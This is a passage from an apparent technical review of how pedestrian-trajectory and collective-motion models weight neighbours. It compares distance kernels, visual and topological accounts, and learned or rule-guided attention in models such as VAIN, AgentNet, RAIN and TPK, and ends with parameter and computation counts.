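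Rio and colleagues scaled the heading differences to run from 0 to 1 and subtracted them from 1. The distance with the largest difference therefore gets a strength of zero, whether or not influence has stopped there. People 3 to 4 metres apart were still walking in fairly similar directions, compared with the average difference of 90 degrees expected if their headings were unrelated. Some of that similarity probably came from staying in the same group, since two people can turn alike because both are following a third. The curve shows that alignment weakens with distance, but it can't show where influence ends. The paper sets the limit at 5 metres, while the notes to *Data for 'Local interactions underlying collective motion in human crowds'* (2017) set it at 4.

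The curve works well in crowds like the ones it came from. When Rio and colleagues used it to simulate one person in a group from the movements of the others, the simulated person's position was off by an average of 0.27 metres over the first three seconds.

Dachner, Wirth and colleagues (2022), from the same laboratory, later tested the range directly in *The visual coupling between neighbours explains local interactions underlying human 'flocking'*. They placed a single row of two, four or eight virtual people in front of a volunteer, with nobody in between, and made the whole row turn by 10 degrees. Volunteers turned by 9.55 degrees when the row started 1.8 metres away, and by 5.16 degrees when it started 8 metres away. At 8 metres, the curve from the real groups gives a strength of 0.0003. However, the volunteers were told to walk with the group, and a commuter might respond less to people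 8 metres ahead.

The number of people in the row made no difference, which suggests that people average their neighbours instead of adding them up. This lends some support to normalising kernel weights, at least where people follow each other. But the usual normalisation, which divides by the total weight, would give the people in the row the same weights at 1.8 and 8 metres, even though the response nearly halved between those distances. Rio and colleagues avoid this by dividing the weighted sum by the number of neighbours, so a distant group has less influence than a near one.

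### Metric, topological and visual neighbourhoods

If people respond to a row 8 metres away, something other than distance must explain why influence faded so quickly in the real groups. Wirth, Dachner and colleagues (2023), in *Is the neighborhood of interaction in human crowds metric, topological, or visual?*, compared three accounts of what determines a neighbour's influence:

- **Metric:** distance in metres.
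- **Topological:** rank, meaning whether the neighbour is the nearest, the second nearest, and so on. Starlings seem to respond to their six or seven nearest neighbours in this way, however tightly the flock is packed.
- **Visual:** what the walker can see, including how fast the neighbour's image moves and how much of the neighbour is hidden behind other people.

In most crowds, the nearest person also ranks first and is the least hidden, so all three accounts make similar predictions. Wirth and colleagues separated them by changing the density of a virtual crowd. In their first experiment, the twelve neighbours started 1.5 and 3.5 metres away in the denser crowd and 3.5 and 7.5 metres away in the sparser one, and a random selection of them turned by 10 degrees. In the second, the four nearest neighbours always started 1.5 to 2.1 metres away, and only they ever turned. The other eight started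 2.3 to 3.7 metres away in the denser crowd and 3.1 to 11.1 metres away in the sparser one, and walked straight on.

Suppose that in the second experiment all four near neighbours turn and the volunteer eventually matches the weighted average heading. With weights from the distance curve and a 5-metre limit, the predicted turn is 5.8 degrees in the dense crowd and 9.1 degrees in the sparse one, because the eight people who walk straight on have less weight when they are farther away. With the rank weights that Wirth and colleagues fitted, which fall from 0.96 for the nearest person to 0.19 for the twelfth, the predicted turn is 5.0 degrees in both crowds.

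| Account | First experiment: response in the denser crowd | Second experiment: response in the denser crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | larger | smaller |
| Topological | the same | the same |
| Visual | larger | smaller |
| Observed | larger | smaller |

The results of both experiments contradict the topological account. The metric and visual accounts both predict the direction correctly, so the choice between them depends on the size of the response. In the first experiment, the two models were almost equally good, with average heading errors of 2.06 degrees for the metric model and 1.96 for the visual one. In the second, the errors were 1.48 and 1.18 degrees, and the metric model consistently turned too far. A model that never turned would have had an error of 2.55 degrees, and the sway of normal walking alone accounts for about 0.75.

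Wirth and colleagues also tracked real groups that started out closely or loosely spaced. Compared with people the same distance apart in the looser groups, people in the denser groups were better aligned at short distances but less aligned beyond 2.75 metres. A fixed curve of influence against distance wouldn't predict this. Wirth and colleagues attribute it to occlusion, since a denser group has more people in between. They conclude that the metric account is a fair approximation and the visual one is the best of the three.

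Their visual model calculates how sharply a walker turns:

$$\ddot{\varphi} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\big(c_1 \cos\beta_i\,\dot{\psi}_i - c_2 \sin\beta_i\,\dot{\theta}_i\big)$$

Here $\ddot{\varphi}$ is the walker's turning acceleration, $n$ is the number of visible neighbours, and $\beta_i$ is the direction in which neighbour $i$ appears, positive to the right. The neighbour's image drifts across the view at the rate $\dot{\psi}_i$ and grows at the rate $\dot{\theta}_i$. The visible share of the neighbour is $v_i$, from 0 to 1, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants fitted to earlier data on people following each other. If someone straight ahead turns right, their image drifts to the right, and the walker turns right to stop the drift. If someone on the left turns right, their image grows, and the walker again turns right. The formula has no distance term because the images of distant people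 already drift and grow more slowly.

### A fixed limit and hidden neighbours

A kernel with a 5-metre limit and no occlusion can wrongly count people the pedestrian can't see and ignore people farther away in plain view. In their second experiment, Dachner and colleagues arranged twelve virtual people in three rows, 2 metres apart, and made one row turn by 10 degrees. Volunteers turned by about 4 degrees when the turning row was the front row, 4 metres away. They turned much less when the turning row was at the same distance but had another row in front of it, 2 metres from the volunteer.

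Part of this drop occurred because the front row kept walking straight and pulled the average towards itself, not because of occlusion. But Dachner and colleagues also tested a distance-only model that accounts for this pull, and its average heading error was 3.45 degrees, compared with 2.47 for the visual model.

The limit is roughly right for dense crowds. Dachner and colleagues note that when people are 1 to 2 metres apart, those nearby can block the view completely within 5 metres. The limit is probably least suitable for sparse scenes such as HOTEL, where a pedestrian may have a clear view of someone 8 metres away.

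If everyone in the three-neighbour scene is on one line, A stands directly between the pedestrian and C. With bodies 40 centimetres wide, A hides C completely until C is 60 centimetres off the line, and C is fully visible only at 1 metre. Inverse-distance weighting with a correct field-of-view test still gives C a weight of 0.20, while the visual model gives C no weight while A hides it. Removing A would also bring C into view, so it would not measure A's influence alone.

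A third person can block a pedestrian's view of a neighbour. A kernel that takes only the positions of the pedestrian and the neighbour cannot represent this occlusion, and neither can an attention score that takes only their features. A designer could multiply each kernel value by the fraction of the neighbour that the pedestrian can see. The weight would stay transparent, but checking it would require everyone's position.

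### The 90-degree limit

Honarvar and Diaz-Mercado count only neighbours within 90 degrees on either side of the walking direction. They cite Grasso, Prevost and colleagues (1998), *Eye-Head Coordination for the Steering of Locomotion in Humans*, as evidence that people have a 180-degree field of view and face the way they walk. Grasso and colleagues studied six people walking round a 90-degree corner. The walkers' heads and eyes turned towards the new direction about a second in advance, even when their eyes were closed. The experiment is about when people turn their heads, so it doesn't support a limit on how far to the side they respond to neighbours. It also suggests a problem with the rule, because people face away from their current walking direction shortly before a corner.

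Rio and colleagues' headset showed only 45 degrees to each side, so their experiments couldn't test a 90-degree limit either. They assumed that limit based on the width of human vision. Their data from real groups do support the general idea that people respond to those in front of them, since the person in the middle tended to turn after the people in front and before the people behind.

Better evidence comes from an older line of research. In *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, Helbing and Molnár (1995) described pedestrians as if forces pushed them towards their destinations and away from walls and other people. They gave full strength to anything within a 200-degree angle of sight and half strength to everything else. Later versions replaced this step with a smooth function of the angle $\varphi$ between the walking direction and the direction to the neighbour:

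$$w(\varphi) = \lambda + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1+\cos\varphi}{2}$$

The parameter $\lambda$ is the weight of a neighbour directly behind a pedestrian, on a scale where a neighbour straight ahead has a weight of 1. Johansson, Helbing and Shukla (2008), in *Specification of a Microscopic Pedestrian Model by Evolutionary Adjustment*, fitted it to videos of pedestrians in Budapest and Stuttgart and found a value of about 0.1. This gives a neighbour exactly to the side a weight of about 0.55. The weight barely changes when a neighbour moves from 89 to 91 degrees away from straight ahead, whereas a hard limit at 90 degrees would reduce it to zero.

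Johansson and colleagues also let the data determine the shape of the function, and found that pedestrians responded only to what happened within the 180 degrees in front of them. This is much stronger evidence for a limit near 90 degrees on each side than the study of corners. A social force variant in *Assessment of Models for Pedestrian Dynamics with Functional Principal Component Analysis* (2015) uses such a hard limit and, unlike Honarvar and Diaz-Mercado's printed rule, accounts for the neighbour's position.

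The videos also show that distance alone explains little. Johansson and colleagues simulated one pedestrian at a time for 1.5 seconds while everyone else moved as in the video. They divided the error in the final position by the distance the real person had covered.

| What the force depends on | Relative error |
|---|---|
| No force from other people | 0.66 |
| Distance | 0.65 |
| Distance and direction to the neighbour | 0.60 |
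| Distance and relative velocity | 0.47 |
| Distance, relative velocity and direction | 0.39 |

A model that used only the distance between people did barely better than one that ignored other people. Adding relative velocity, which shows whether two people are approaching each other, helped most. The comparison is a little rough because Johansson and colleagues also chose the parameters to reproduce how walking speed falls as a crowd gets denser. They too cut off the forces at around 5 metres in their large simulations, but only to save computing time.

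### Following and avoiding

The social forces in these simulations push people apart, whereas the curve from Rio and colleagues describes how people match each other's direction. Avoidance may not weaken with distance in the same way. Rio and colleagues' wider model of walking has a separate component for avoiding moving obstacles.

In the model by Dachner and colleagues, one rule does both jobs. In five recordings, the front of a real group made a U-turn and walked back towards the people behind, who kept walking forwards. The simulated walker slowed down and backed away instead, because its rule works to stop the images of approaching people from growing. Dachner and colleagues suggest that the model may only need to distinguish people's fronts from their backs.

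Seconds may be a better unit than metres for measuring avoidance. *How many moving obstacles do we respond to at once?* (Veprek and Warren, 2024) compared a rule that people respond to a fixed number of nearest obstacles with one that they respond to all obstacles within a certain time. The time rule explained avoidance in a crowd best. In the virtual-reality study *Spatio-temporal collision envelope in virtual reality walking with colliding pedestrians*, the smallest gap people allowed averaged 0.77 seconds to collision when the other person approached head-on, and the gaps were consistent across distances and walking speeds.

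In the scene with three neighbours, the pedestrian and C approach each other at 2.5 metres per second, so C is 1.6 seconds away. A is much closer but walks at the same speed as the pedestrian, so the two never meet. A rule for avoidance would rank C first, but the curve for following gives A a strength of 0.71 and C only 0.05. A 5-metre limit also gives different warning times, two seconds for an oncoming walker and four seconds for someone standing still.

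Recent studies of avoidance measure things other than how the response weakens with distance. Liang and Lee (2026), in *Simulation of collision avoidance behavior in crowd movement by data-driven approach*, analysed 30 encounters between two people walking towards each other in a corridor. Pedestrians typically accelerated sideways early in the encounter. Some kept accelerating until they were level with the other person, while others reduced or reversed the acceleration, perhaps because they expected the adjustment they had already made to be enough.

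Liang and Lee used this finding to train a crowd simulator, adding a penalty for predicted collisions with neighbours who are walking the opposite way along the corridor. Honarvar and Diaz-Mercado's view rule, as printed, would exclude these neighbours. With the penalty, collisions between people walking in opposite directions fell to about the level seen in controlled experiments with real people. To choose neighbours, Liang and Lee divided the floor into cells, each containing the points closest to one person, and counted two people as neighbours if their cells shared an edge. This method sets no distance limit, so neighbours can be far apart in a sparse crowd.

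*ACME* (2026), a dataset of pedestrians in several countries, records how close people come to each other in different directions. In corridors in the United States and Singapore, people left about 2.5 metres in front of them, more than in other directions. They also left less room at the sides in corridors than in open spaces. A person may therefore respond to a neighbour 1 metre to the side in an open square but not in a corridor, yet a distance kernel gives the neighbour the same value in both places.

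The gap also varies between people. *Pedestrian Collision Detection and Avoidance in Cerebral Visual Impairment* (2026) reports that people whose brains have difficulty processing what they see kept 0.5 to 1 second more between themselves and a possible collision than a control group did.

These measurements describe how people steer and how much room they leave, but not how an oncoming person's influence changes with distance. An experiment like Dachner and colleagues' could measure this influence by having one virtual person walk towards the volunteer and change course at different distances. Kernel designers could then use one curve for companions and another for oncoming people.

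## Learned weights restricted by geometry

As a middle option between a fixed curve and unrestricted attention, a designer can let training set the weights but limit what they may depend on. MTP-GO's distance kernel stays close to a fixed formula because it has only a single learned width. Other models leave much more to training, and in some of them a person can still see how the geometry of a scene determines the weights.

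### Attention as a kernel on learned vectors

Hoshen (2017), in *VAIN*, computes attention with a kernel. A small network turns each agent's features into a list of ten numbers, $a_i$, and the weight depends only on the distance between two agents' lists:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert a_i - a_j\rVert^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i}\exp(-\lVert a_i - a_k\rVert^2)}$$

If training happened to make $a_i$ the agent's position, this would be an ordinary distance kernel. But it could equally make $a_i$ the position that the agent will reach in 1.6 seconds at its current velocity. In the scene with three neighbours, where everyone walks at 1.25 metres per second, the two choices give very different weights:

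| Neighbour | Weight if $a$ is the current position | Weight if $a$ is the position in 1.6 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| A, 1 m ahead | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| B, 2 m behind | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| C, 4 m ahead, oncoming | 0.00 | 0.72 |

In a simulation of 50 balls bouncing in a box, Hoshen found a pattern similar to the one in the right-hand column. In one scene, a ball on a collision course with the target got much more attention than a closer ball that was going to miss it.

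The formula is also close to the attention in Transformers. Expanding the square gives

$$-\lVert a_i - a_j\rVert^2 = -\lVert a_i\rVert^2 + 2\,a_i \cdot a_j - \lVert a_j\rVert^2$$

The first term is the same for all of an agent's neighbours, so it cancels in the softmax. That leaves a Transformer-style dot product and a term that depends only on the neighbour. Whether a weight is explainable therefore depends on whether a person can interpret its inputs, rather than on its mathematical form. Anyone can measure two positions on a pavement, but the ten numbers in $a_i$ have no stated meaning. Hoshen could interpret the maps for the balls and for a football match, but called those for chess "not easily interpretable".

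In the football maps, the nearest players got the most attention. But the average forecast error was 1.03 metres with attention and 1.04 for a similar network without it, so the weights hardly affected the accuracy. For the bouncing balls, attention lowered the error from 0.510 to 0.135.

### A weighting function simple enough to plot

In *Deep attention networks reveal the rules of collective motion in zebrafish*, Heras, Romero-Ferrero and colleagues (2019) kept the inputs interpretable. They filmed groups of 60, 80 and 100 young zebrafish and trained a network to predict whether a fish would turn left or right over the next second.

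For each of the 25 nearest neighbours, one part of the network produces a vote, $u_j$, which is positive for a right turn and negative for a left turn. Another part produces a positive number, $W$, from the fish's own speed $v$, the neighbour's speed $v_j$, and the neighbour's position relative to the fish, $(x_j, y_j)$. The prediction is a weighted average of the votes:

$$z = \sum_j w_j u_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{W(v, v_j, x_j, y_j)}{\sum_k W(v, v_k, x_k, y_k)}$$

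The logistic function then turns $z$ into the probability of a right turn. If one neighbour has a weight of 0.7 and a vote of +2, and another has a weight of 0.3 and a vote of −1, then $z$ is 1.1 and the probability is 75%.

Both parts are neural networks with tens of thousands of parameters, too many for anyone to understand by reading them. But $W$ has only four inputs, so Heras and colleagues could plot it as a set of maps. Each map shows $W$ for every position around the fish, with the two speeds held fixed. Readers can look up a weight and see how it would change if the neighbour were faster or farther away. The votes can be plotted the same way, but they depend on six quantities and need more plots.

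The design also avoids several of the problems that make weights unfaithful. No later layer processes the sum, and the fish's own movement can affect $z$ only through the neighbours' terms, so each neighbour contributes exactly $w_j u_j$ to $z$. A neighbour with a large weight can still have a vote near zero, so the explanation requires the votes as well as the maps of $W$.

This openness cost very little accuracy. The table gives the share of correct predictions for turns of 20 to 160 degrees.

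| Model | Correct side |
|---|---|
| The fish's own movement only | 60% |
| Attention, trained with neighbours' paths shifted in time | 70.3% |
| Attention with the four-input weights | 85.1–85.3% |
| Network without a separate weighting function | 85.6% |

Heras and colleagues also tried equal weights, which were less accurate than the learned ones.

The second row comes from shifting each fish's path in time, by two and a half minutes on average, so that its neighbours could not have influenced it. They still raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points, so a gain in accuracy is not by itself evidence of interaction. The gain likely arises in part because the positions of other fish indicate where the wall of the tank is, much as parked cars may help a driving model locate the road. In the maps of the votes, the fish seems to turn the opposite way from neighbours 5 to 7 body lengths behind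 it. The same pattern appears with the shifted paths, and Heras and colleagues suspect that it comes from the walls. But the weight maps from shifted paths showed hardly any structure, so most of the pattern in the maps from real paths probably comes from interaction.

The real maps show several rules:

- Closer neighbours have more weight, and neighbours behind the fish have less.
- Faster neighbours have more weight, especially when they are close by and to the side.
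- The faster the fish itself swims, the more the weight shifts to neighbours in front.
- When $W$ also receives the neighbour's orientation, neighbours on an immediate collision course have more weight.

An inverse-distance kernel would capture only part of the first rule. The votes also depend on speed. Fish tend to align with fast neighbours, turn towards slow ones several body lengths to the side, and turn away from slow ones close by.

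Heras and colleagues also estimated how many neighbours a fish responds to at once, with the formula

$$N = \exp\Big(-\sum_j w_j \ln w_j\Big)$$

This gives 25 if all 25 neighbours have equal weights and 1 if a single neighbour has all the weight. The inverse-distance weights of 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14 from the pedestrian scene would count as 2.6 neighbours. For groups of 100 fish the average was 16.6, and the number could change within a second. A kernel that averages over a fixed number of neighbours would not capture these changes.

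To check the method, Heras and colleagues simulated fish that turn away from close neighbours, align with those at middle distances and approach distant ones. The trained network recovered the three zones, even when they moved one zone forward, stretched it into an ellipse or added a blind angle. It also recovered the average number of interacting neighbours, which ranged from 3 to 23, although for this test they gave the weighting function each neighbour's rank by distance as an extra input.

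The maps changed little with the number of layers or neurons, whereas the helpful agents in the driving predictors differed between training runs. The choice of inputs is less settled, because a weighting function that uses the neighbour's velocity but not the fish's own speed predicted about equally well. Each set of maps correctly describes its own model, but predictive accuracy alone doesn't show which set better describes the fish.

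*A study of transfer of information in animal collectives using deep learning tools* (Romero-Ferrero, Heras and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by the same group, supports the role of speed. Some of the fish had learned to swim towards a light to get food, and the others followed them. The untrained fish gave more weight to neighbours in front than to those at the side or behind, and more so the faster the neighbour swam.

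Nobody appears to have trained such a model on pedestrians, although the same four inputs are available in every pedestrian dataset. Researchers who did so could plot the model's weights next to the curves from the virtual-reality experiments.

### Simulated systems with known interactions

An advantage of simulations over real crowds is that the researcher knows who influences whom. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha et al., 2025) describes several studies that treat attention as a measure of interaction strength. The justification is that a source with zero weight is irrelevant to the prediction. This is correct for a single layer, but a source with a large weight isn't necessarily important.

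Ha and Jeong (2021), in *Unraveling hidden interactions in complex systems with deep learning*, designed AgentNet to make the reverse inference safer. Unusually, it gives each neighbour a separate weight for every quantity it predicts, such as velocity in the x and y directions, and uses a separate decoder to turn each weighted sum into a forecast. It also replaces softmax with the logistic function, so each weight lies between 0 and 1 regardless of the others. A lone neighbour at the far end of a square can therefore have a weight near zero, whereas softmax without self-loops would always give it a weight of 1.

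Ha and Jeong compared the weights with the true interactions in three simulations:

- **Cellular automaton.** Each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on its eight adjacent cells. The network started with no information about which cells mattered, and its attention narrowed to those eight during training. It predicted every unseen case correctly.
- **Flocking model.** Each agent averages its velocity with those of agents less than 1 metre away and within 120 degrees of its heading. Agents inside this region got weights near 1, and agents outside got weights near 0.
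- **Self-propelled particles.** Particles repel each other with a force that depends on distance. The weights for x and y velocity rose in proportion to the x and y components of the force.

Ordinary graph attention gives one weight per neighbour, and for the particles that weight matched neither component of the force. A version with three heads still forecast the particles moderately well, with an ADE of 0.065 and an FDE of 0.087, compared with 0.041 and 0.064 for AgentNet. A network can therefore make reasonable forecasts while its attention misrepresents the forces. AgentNet's weights matched the force only after Ha and Jeong multiplied them by a constant. This rescaling is hard to avoid because a network can halve a weight and double the message without changing their product.

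These are pictures and plots, whereas *RAIN* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2021) provides a recovery score. (Wetzel and colleagues describe a different model called RAIN, by Ha and Jeong, which infers interaction strengths that stay constant over time.) The model by Li and colleagues restricts attention by deleting links instead of using a geometric formula. A component trained by reinforcement learning keeps or discards each link and is rewarded for choices that lead to better forecasts. Graph attention then weights the remaining neighbours.

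The test used simulated particles, some charged and some not. Charged particles attract or repel one another, and uncharged ones drift in straight lines. The task was to find which pairs exert a force on each other, without labels. F1 is more informative than accuracy here because the numbers of interacting and non-interacting pairs differ greatly.

| Method | Pairs classified correctly | F1 |
|---|---|---|
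| Correlations between encoded paths | 71.9% | 0.57 |
| NRI, an earlier method for inferring links | 85.5% | 0.71 |
| DNRI, a version of NRI with changing links | 87.5% | 0.74 |
| RAIN, selecting links without reinforcement learning | 89.3% | 0.80 |
| RAIN | 93.5% | 0.86 |
| Classifier trained on the true links | 97.5% | 0.92 |

RAIN found about 81% of the real links, and about 92% of the links it kept were real. These scores measure the component that deletes links, not the attention coefficients. Li and colleagues show attention without link deletion only in example maps, where it sometimes gave large weights to particles that exerted no force.

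Some of the links RAIN missed joined particles too far apart for the force between them to matter much, and the forecasts were still good. A map without those links is wrong about the physics but may be faithful to the model, since a discarded neighbour sends no message to the target. Deleting links also improved forecasts in real traffic. On nuScenes, the best-of-20 ADE after four seconds fell from 0.63 to 0.54 metres for vehicles and from 0.32 to 0.26 metres for pedestrians. The true links in this dataset are unknown, so the improvement doesn't show that the model kept the right ones.

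A method needs to succeed on simulations, but crowds are harder in at least one respect. Ha and Jeong assume that agents interact in pairs and that the strength of each interaction depends only on the states of those two agents. This leaves out effects such as one person blocking a pedestrian's view of another. They note that extra layers could represent interactions among three or more agents but would make each weight harder to interpret.

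Ha and Jeong also applied AgentNet to a flock of chimney swifts. The weights were largest for birds close by, ahead and somewhat below, which fits what biologists know about birds' vision. Ha and Jeong go too far in calling the weights a "causal" interaction strength because the attention is tied to how well the network predicts. The time-shifted zebrafish also improved predictions, even though they had no influence.

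### The rule in TPK

*TPK* leaves attention free in principle but uses a hand-written rule to pull it towards what people expect. Its motivating example is a driving scene from Argoverse 2, a large dataset of recorded traffic. In that scene, HPTR, a Transformer-based predictor, gave little attention to the car directly in front of the target vehicle and a lot to one far behind.

An earlier pedestrian predictor, *SKGACN* (2023), multiplied attention by a score based on distance, relative velocity and heading. TPK's designers wanted a rule that also suits vehicles and cyclists, and called theirs DG-SFM. It takes the repulsive field around each agent from the social force model, stretches it into an egg shape along the agent's direction of travel and adds two terms:

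$$\beta^A_{ij} = V(r_j;\, r_i, v_i), \qquad \beta^B_{ij} = V(r_i^*;\, r_j^*, v_j) - V(r_i;\, r_j, v_j)$$

Here $V(r;\, r_k, v_k)$ is the strength at point $r$ of the field around agent $k$, which has position $r_k$ and velocity $v_k$. An asterisk marks a position one second later if every agent keeps its current velocity. The term $\beta^A$ is large if the neighbour is inside the target's personal space, and $\beta^B$ is large if the target is about to move deeper into the neighbour's. A softmax over the weighted sum of the two terms gives the final score, $\beta_{ij}$.

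The pedestrian scene shows what $\beta^B$ adds. For simplicity, the numbers below use a round field, $\exp(-\text{distance})$, and give both terms equal weight. An egg-shaped field would lower the score of B, who is behind.

| Neighbour | $\beta^A$ | $\beta^B$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

C is far away now but will be 1.5 metres away in one second, so it ranks above B. A parked car that the target has already passed would get a negative $\beta^B$. The rule is sensible, and a person can check it with a calculator.

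The weights still depend on the scale of the sums. Applying softmax directly to the sums gives 0.38, 0.30 and 0.33, which are nearly equal. Multiplying the sums by ten first gives 0.75, 0.07 and 0.18.

### Two ways to combine the rule with attention

TPK's designers compared two methods. In multiply-and-renormalise, which SKGACN also used, the combined weight is

$$\alpha^{\text{cmb}}_{ij} = \frac{\alpha_{ij}\,\beta_{ij}}{\sum_k \alpha_{ik}\,\beta_{ik}}$$

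where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the ordinary attention coefficient. In gating-and-loss, a small network computes a gate $\sigma_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 for each neighbour, and the combined weight, before normalisation, is

$$\alpha^{\text{cmb}}_{ij} = \sigma_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij} + (1-\sigma_{ij})\,\beta_{ij}$$

The gates range from 0, which uses only the rule, to 1, which uses only the attention. Training penalizes divergence between the combined weights and the rule to keep the network from setting every gate to 1. This penalty counts a tenth as much as the other training goals. When it counted equally, the network matched the rule almost perfectly at the expense of its forecasts.

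With the sharper set of rule scores and the attention coefficients from the original scene, the two methods give similar results:

| Neighbour | Rule | Attention | Multiplied and renormalised | Gates of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.35 |

Multiplication guarantees less than it seems to. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from a softmax, so multiplying and renormalising them amounts to adding their scores. If $b_{ij}$ is the rule's score before softmax and $e_{ij}$ is the attention score, then

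$$\alpha^{\text{cmb}}_{ij} \propto \exp(e_{ij} + b_{ij})$$

An attention layer would cancel the rule completely if it learned to include $-b_{ij}$ in its own score. Training could at least approximate this if ignoring the rule improved the forecasts, because the rule uses only positions and velocities, which the network also receives. The penalty in gating-and-loss discourages this cancellation.

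### Forecast errors and departures from the rule

To measure interpretability, TPK's designers calculated how far the attention in each scene departed from the rule,

$$\Delta\alpha_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\lvert \alpha_{ij} - \beta_{ij}\rvert$$

with $n$ the number of neighbours, and correlated this with the forecast error (minADE for the best of six paths).

| Model | Rule | Correlation with error |
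|---|---|---|
| Attention without guidance | SKGACN | 0.03 |
| Attention without guidance | DG-SFM | 0.13 |
| Multiply-and-renormalise | SKGACN | 0.14 |
| Gating-and-loss | SKGACN | 0.22 |
| Gating-and-loss | DG-SFM | 0.23 |
| Gating-and-loss | inverse distance | −0.13 |
| Final model, gating-and-loss | DG-SFM | 0.12 |

The TPK paper interprets the 0.13 as a sign that forecasts tend to be wrong when attention departs from human reasoning, and the rise to 0.23 as an improvement in interpretability. It suggests that a self-driving car could monitor the difference between the two, attention and human reasoning, and alert a safety driver when it grows large.

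The evidence for this is weak. A correlation of 0.23 accounts for about 5% of the variation in error, so an alarm based on it would often be wrong. The final model has separate interaction layers for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and a component that rules out physically impossible movements. In this model, the correlation is 0.12, slightly below the value for attention without guidance. The designers also had two sets of scores, one from before they were combined with the rule and one from after, and used whichever gave the stronger correlation.

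A higher correlation also doesn't mean that attention follows the rule more closely. If a network followed the rule perfectly, $\Delta\alpha$ would be zero in every scene and the correlation would be undefined. The average size of $\Delta\alpha$ before and after guidance would measure this directly, but TPK doesn't report it.

The number of neighbours may also affect the result. Both sets of weights sum to 1, so $\Delta\alpha$ can't exceed $2/n$, which is 1 with two neighbours and 0.1 with twenty. If forecasts are worse on open roads with little traffic, the error will rise with $\Delta\alpha$ even if attention doesn't affect the error. This can't fully explain the result, since the three rules gave different correlations, but it makes small correlations hard to interpret.

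The row for inverse distance is relevant to the dispute about kernels because forecasts were, if anything, slightly better when attention departed from inverse distance. TPK dismisses this correlation as not meaningful and attributes it to distance being a poor representation of human intuition. But the correlation is as large as the 0.13 that TPK calls statistically significant.

If bad attention caused the errors, correcting it should improve the forecasts. Adding a DG-SFM-guided layer to HPTR left the minADE at 0.82 metres and lowered the minFDE from 1.49 to 1.46 metres. Both measures got slightly worse for vehicles alone. Guidance therefore seems to do little harm to accuracy, which is a point in its favour, but the results don't suggest that departures from the rule were causing many errors. An unusual manoeuvre could easily produce both a strange attention map and a bad forecast.

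### Whether guided attention is more faithful

With DG-SFM, the attention map for the Argoverse scene looks right because the car in front now has a large weight and the car far behind has a small one. The rule encodes human expectations and the penalty favors weights that agree with it, so the map is almost certain to become more plausible. This does not show whether the map is also more faithful.

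The case for faithfulness rests mainly on where the guided layer sits. TPK places it last in the encoder, so its output goes straight to the decoder, which produces the forecasts. TPK argues that this position gives the layer the strongest influence on what the decoder receives. The map also shows the same combined weights that multiply the messages. If the car behind has a weight of 0.02, its message shrinks to 2% of its size in that layer. If a network had to send its information about other agents through such a layer, it would have to rely on the neighbours that the rule favours.

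But information can bypass that layer, because agents also exchange information in the earlier Transformer layers, which the designers deliberately left unconstrained. By the time the guided layer runs, the car behind may already have influenced both the target's own features and the message from the car in front. Suppose an earlier layer gave the car behind a weight of 0.5 and the target's features then passed through the last layer unchanged. The car behind would still have a large effect on the forecast, while the map would show a weight of 0.02. Pruthi and colleagues trained text classifiers that put little attention on gendered words but still relied on them, which shows that training can produce this kind of mismatch.

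TPK also does not show that the car far behind affected HPTR's forecast, so the forecast may have had a sensible basis even though the attention map looks odd.

A removal test could settle both points by measuring how far each model's forecast moves when the car behind is removed. The comparison should use the same network with and without the rule, because TPK's final model differs from HPTR in other ways. If the rule makes the forecast less sensitive to the car behind, it has changed what the model relies on. If the forecast moves as much as before, the car behind still influences it, but the new map no longer shows that influence.

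## Parameter counts, training time and inference time

Honarvar and Diaz-Mercado also object to attention because they believe it greatly increases training time and the number of parameters. The parameter claim takes only a few lines of arithmetic to check, but the training time claim is harder to check because published timings mostly compare whole models that differ in much more than their neighbour weights.

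### Parameters in one layer

A graph layer that turns $F$ input features into $F'$ output features needs a matrix of $F \times F'$ parameters. Computing the neighbour weights with a kernel adds no parameters, while the original attention layer adds a vector $\mathbf{a}$ with $2F'$ entries. GATv2 applies its matrix to the concatenated features of both agents, so the matrix is twice as large, and its vector has $F'$ entries.

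| Layer | Parameters | 2 inputs, 5 outputs | 64 inputs, 64 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | $FF'$ | 10 | 4,096 |
| Original attention, one head | $FF' + 2F'$ | 20 | 4,224 |
| GATv2, one head | $2FF' + F'$ | 25 | 8,256 |

The smaller layer would suit Social-STGCNN, which takes in two coordinates per person and describes each future position with five numbers (two means, two standard deviations and a correlation). Attention doubles that layer's parameters from 10 to 20. *Semantics-STGCNN* (2021), which extends Social-STGCNN to several classes of road user, gives the original model's total as 7,563 parameters, so the extra 10 would increase it by 0.13%. Original attention adds 3% to the parameters of the larger layer.

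Veličković and colleagues note that using $K$ heads multiplies the parameters by $K$, which is true if each head has as many outputs as the single head it replaces. With 64 inputs, eight heads with 8 outputs each need $8 \times (64 \times 8 + 2 \times 8) = 4{,}224$ parameters, the same number as one head with 64 outputs.

### Arithmetic for a crowd

Suppose $N$ people all see one another and each also counts as their own neighbour. Any of these layers multiplies everyone's features by the matrix, which takes $NFF'$ multiplications, and then multiplies $N^2$ messages by their neighbour weights, which takes $N^2F'$. Original attention also needs the receiver's part and the neighbour's part of the score, once per person:

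$$\underbrace{NFF' + N^2F'}_{\text{kernel}} \qquad \underbrace{NFF' + N^2F' + 2NF'}_{\text{original attention}} \qquad \underbrace{2NFF' + 2N^2F'}_{\text{GATv2}}$$

GATv2 takes twice as much computation as a kernel layer because it transforms each person's features once as receiver and once as neighbour, and then combines a vector for every pair.

These counts leave out a few steps per pair that don't depend on the number of features. For each pair, attention adds two numbers, applies LeakyReLU, takes an exponential and divides. The inverse-distance kernel requires two subtractions, two squares, a sum, a square root and a division, so it has no obvious advantage in these steps.

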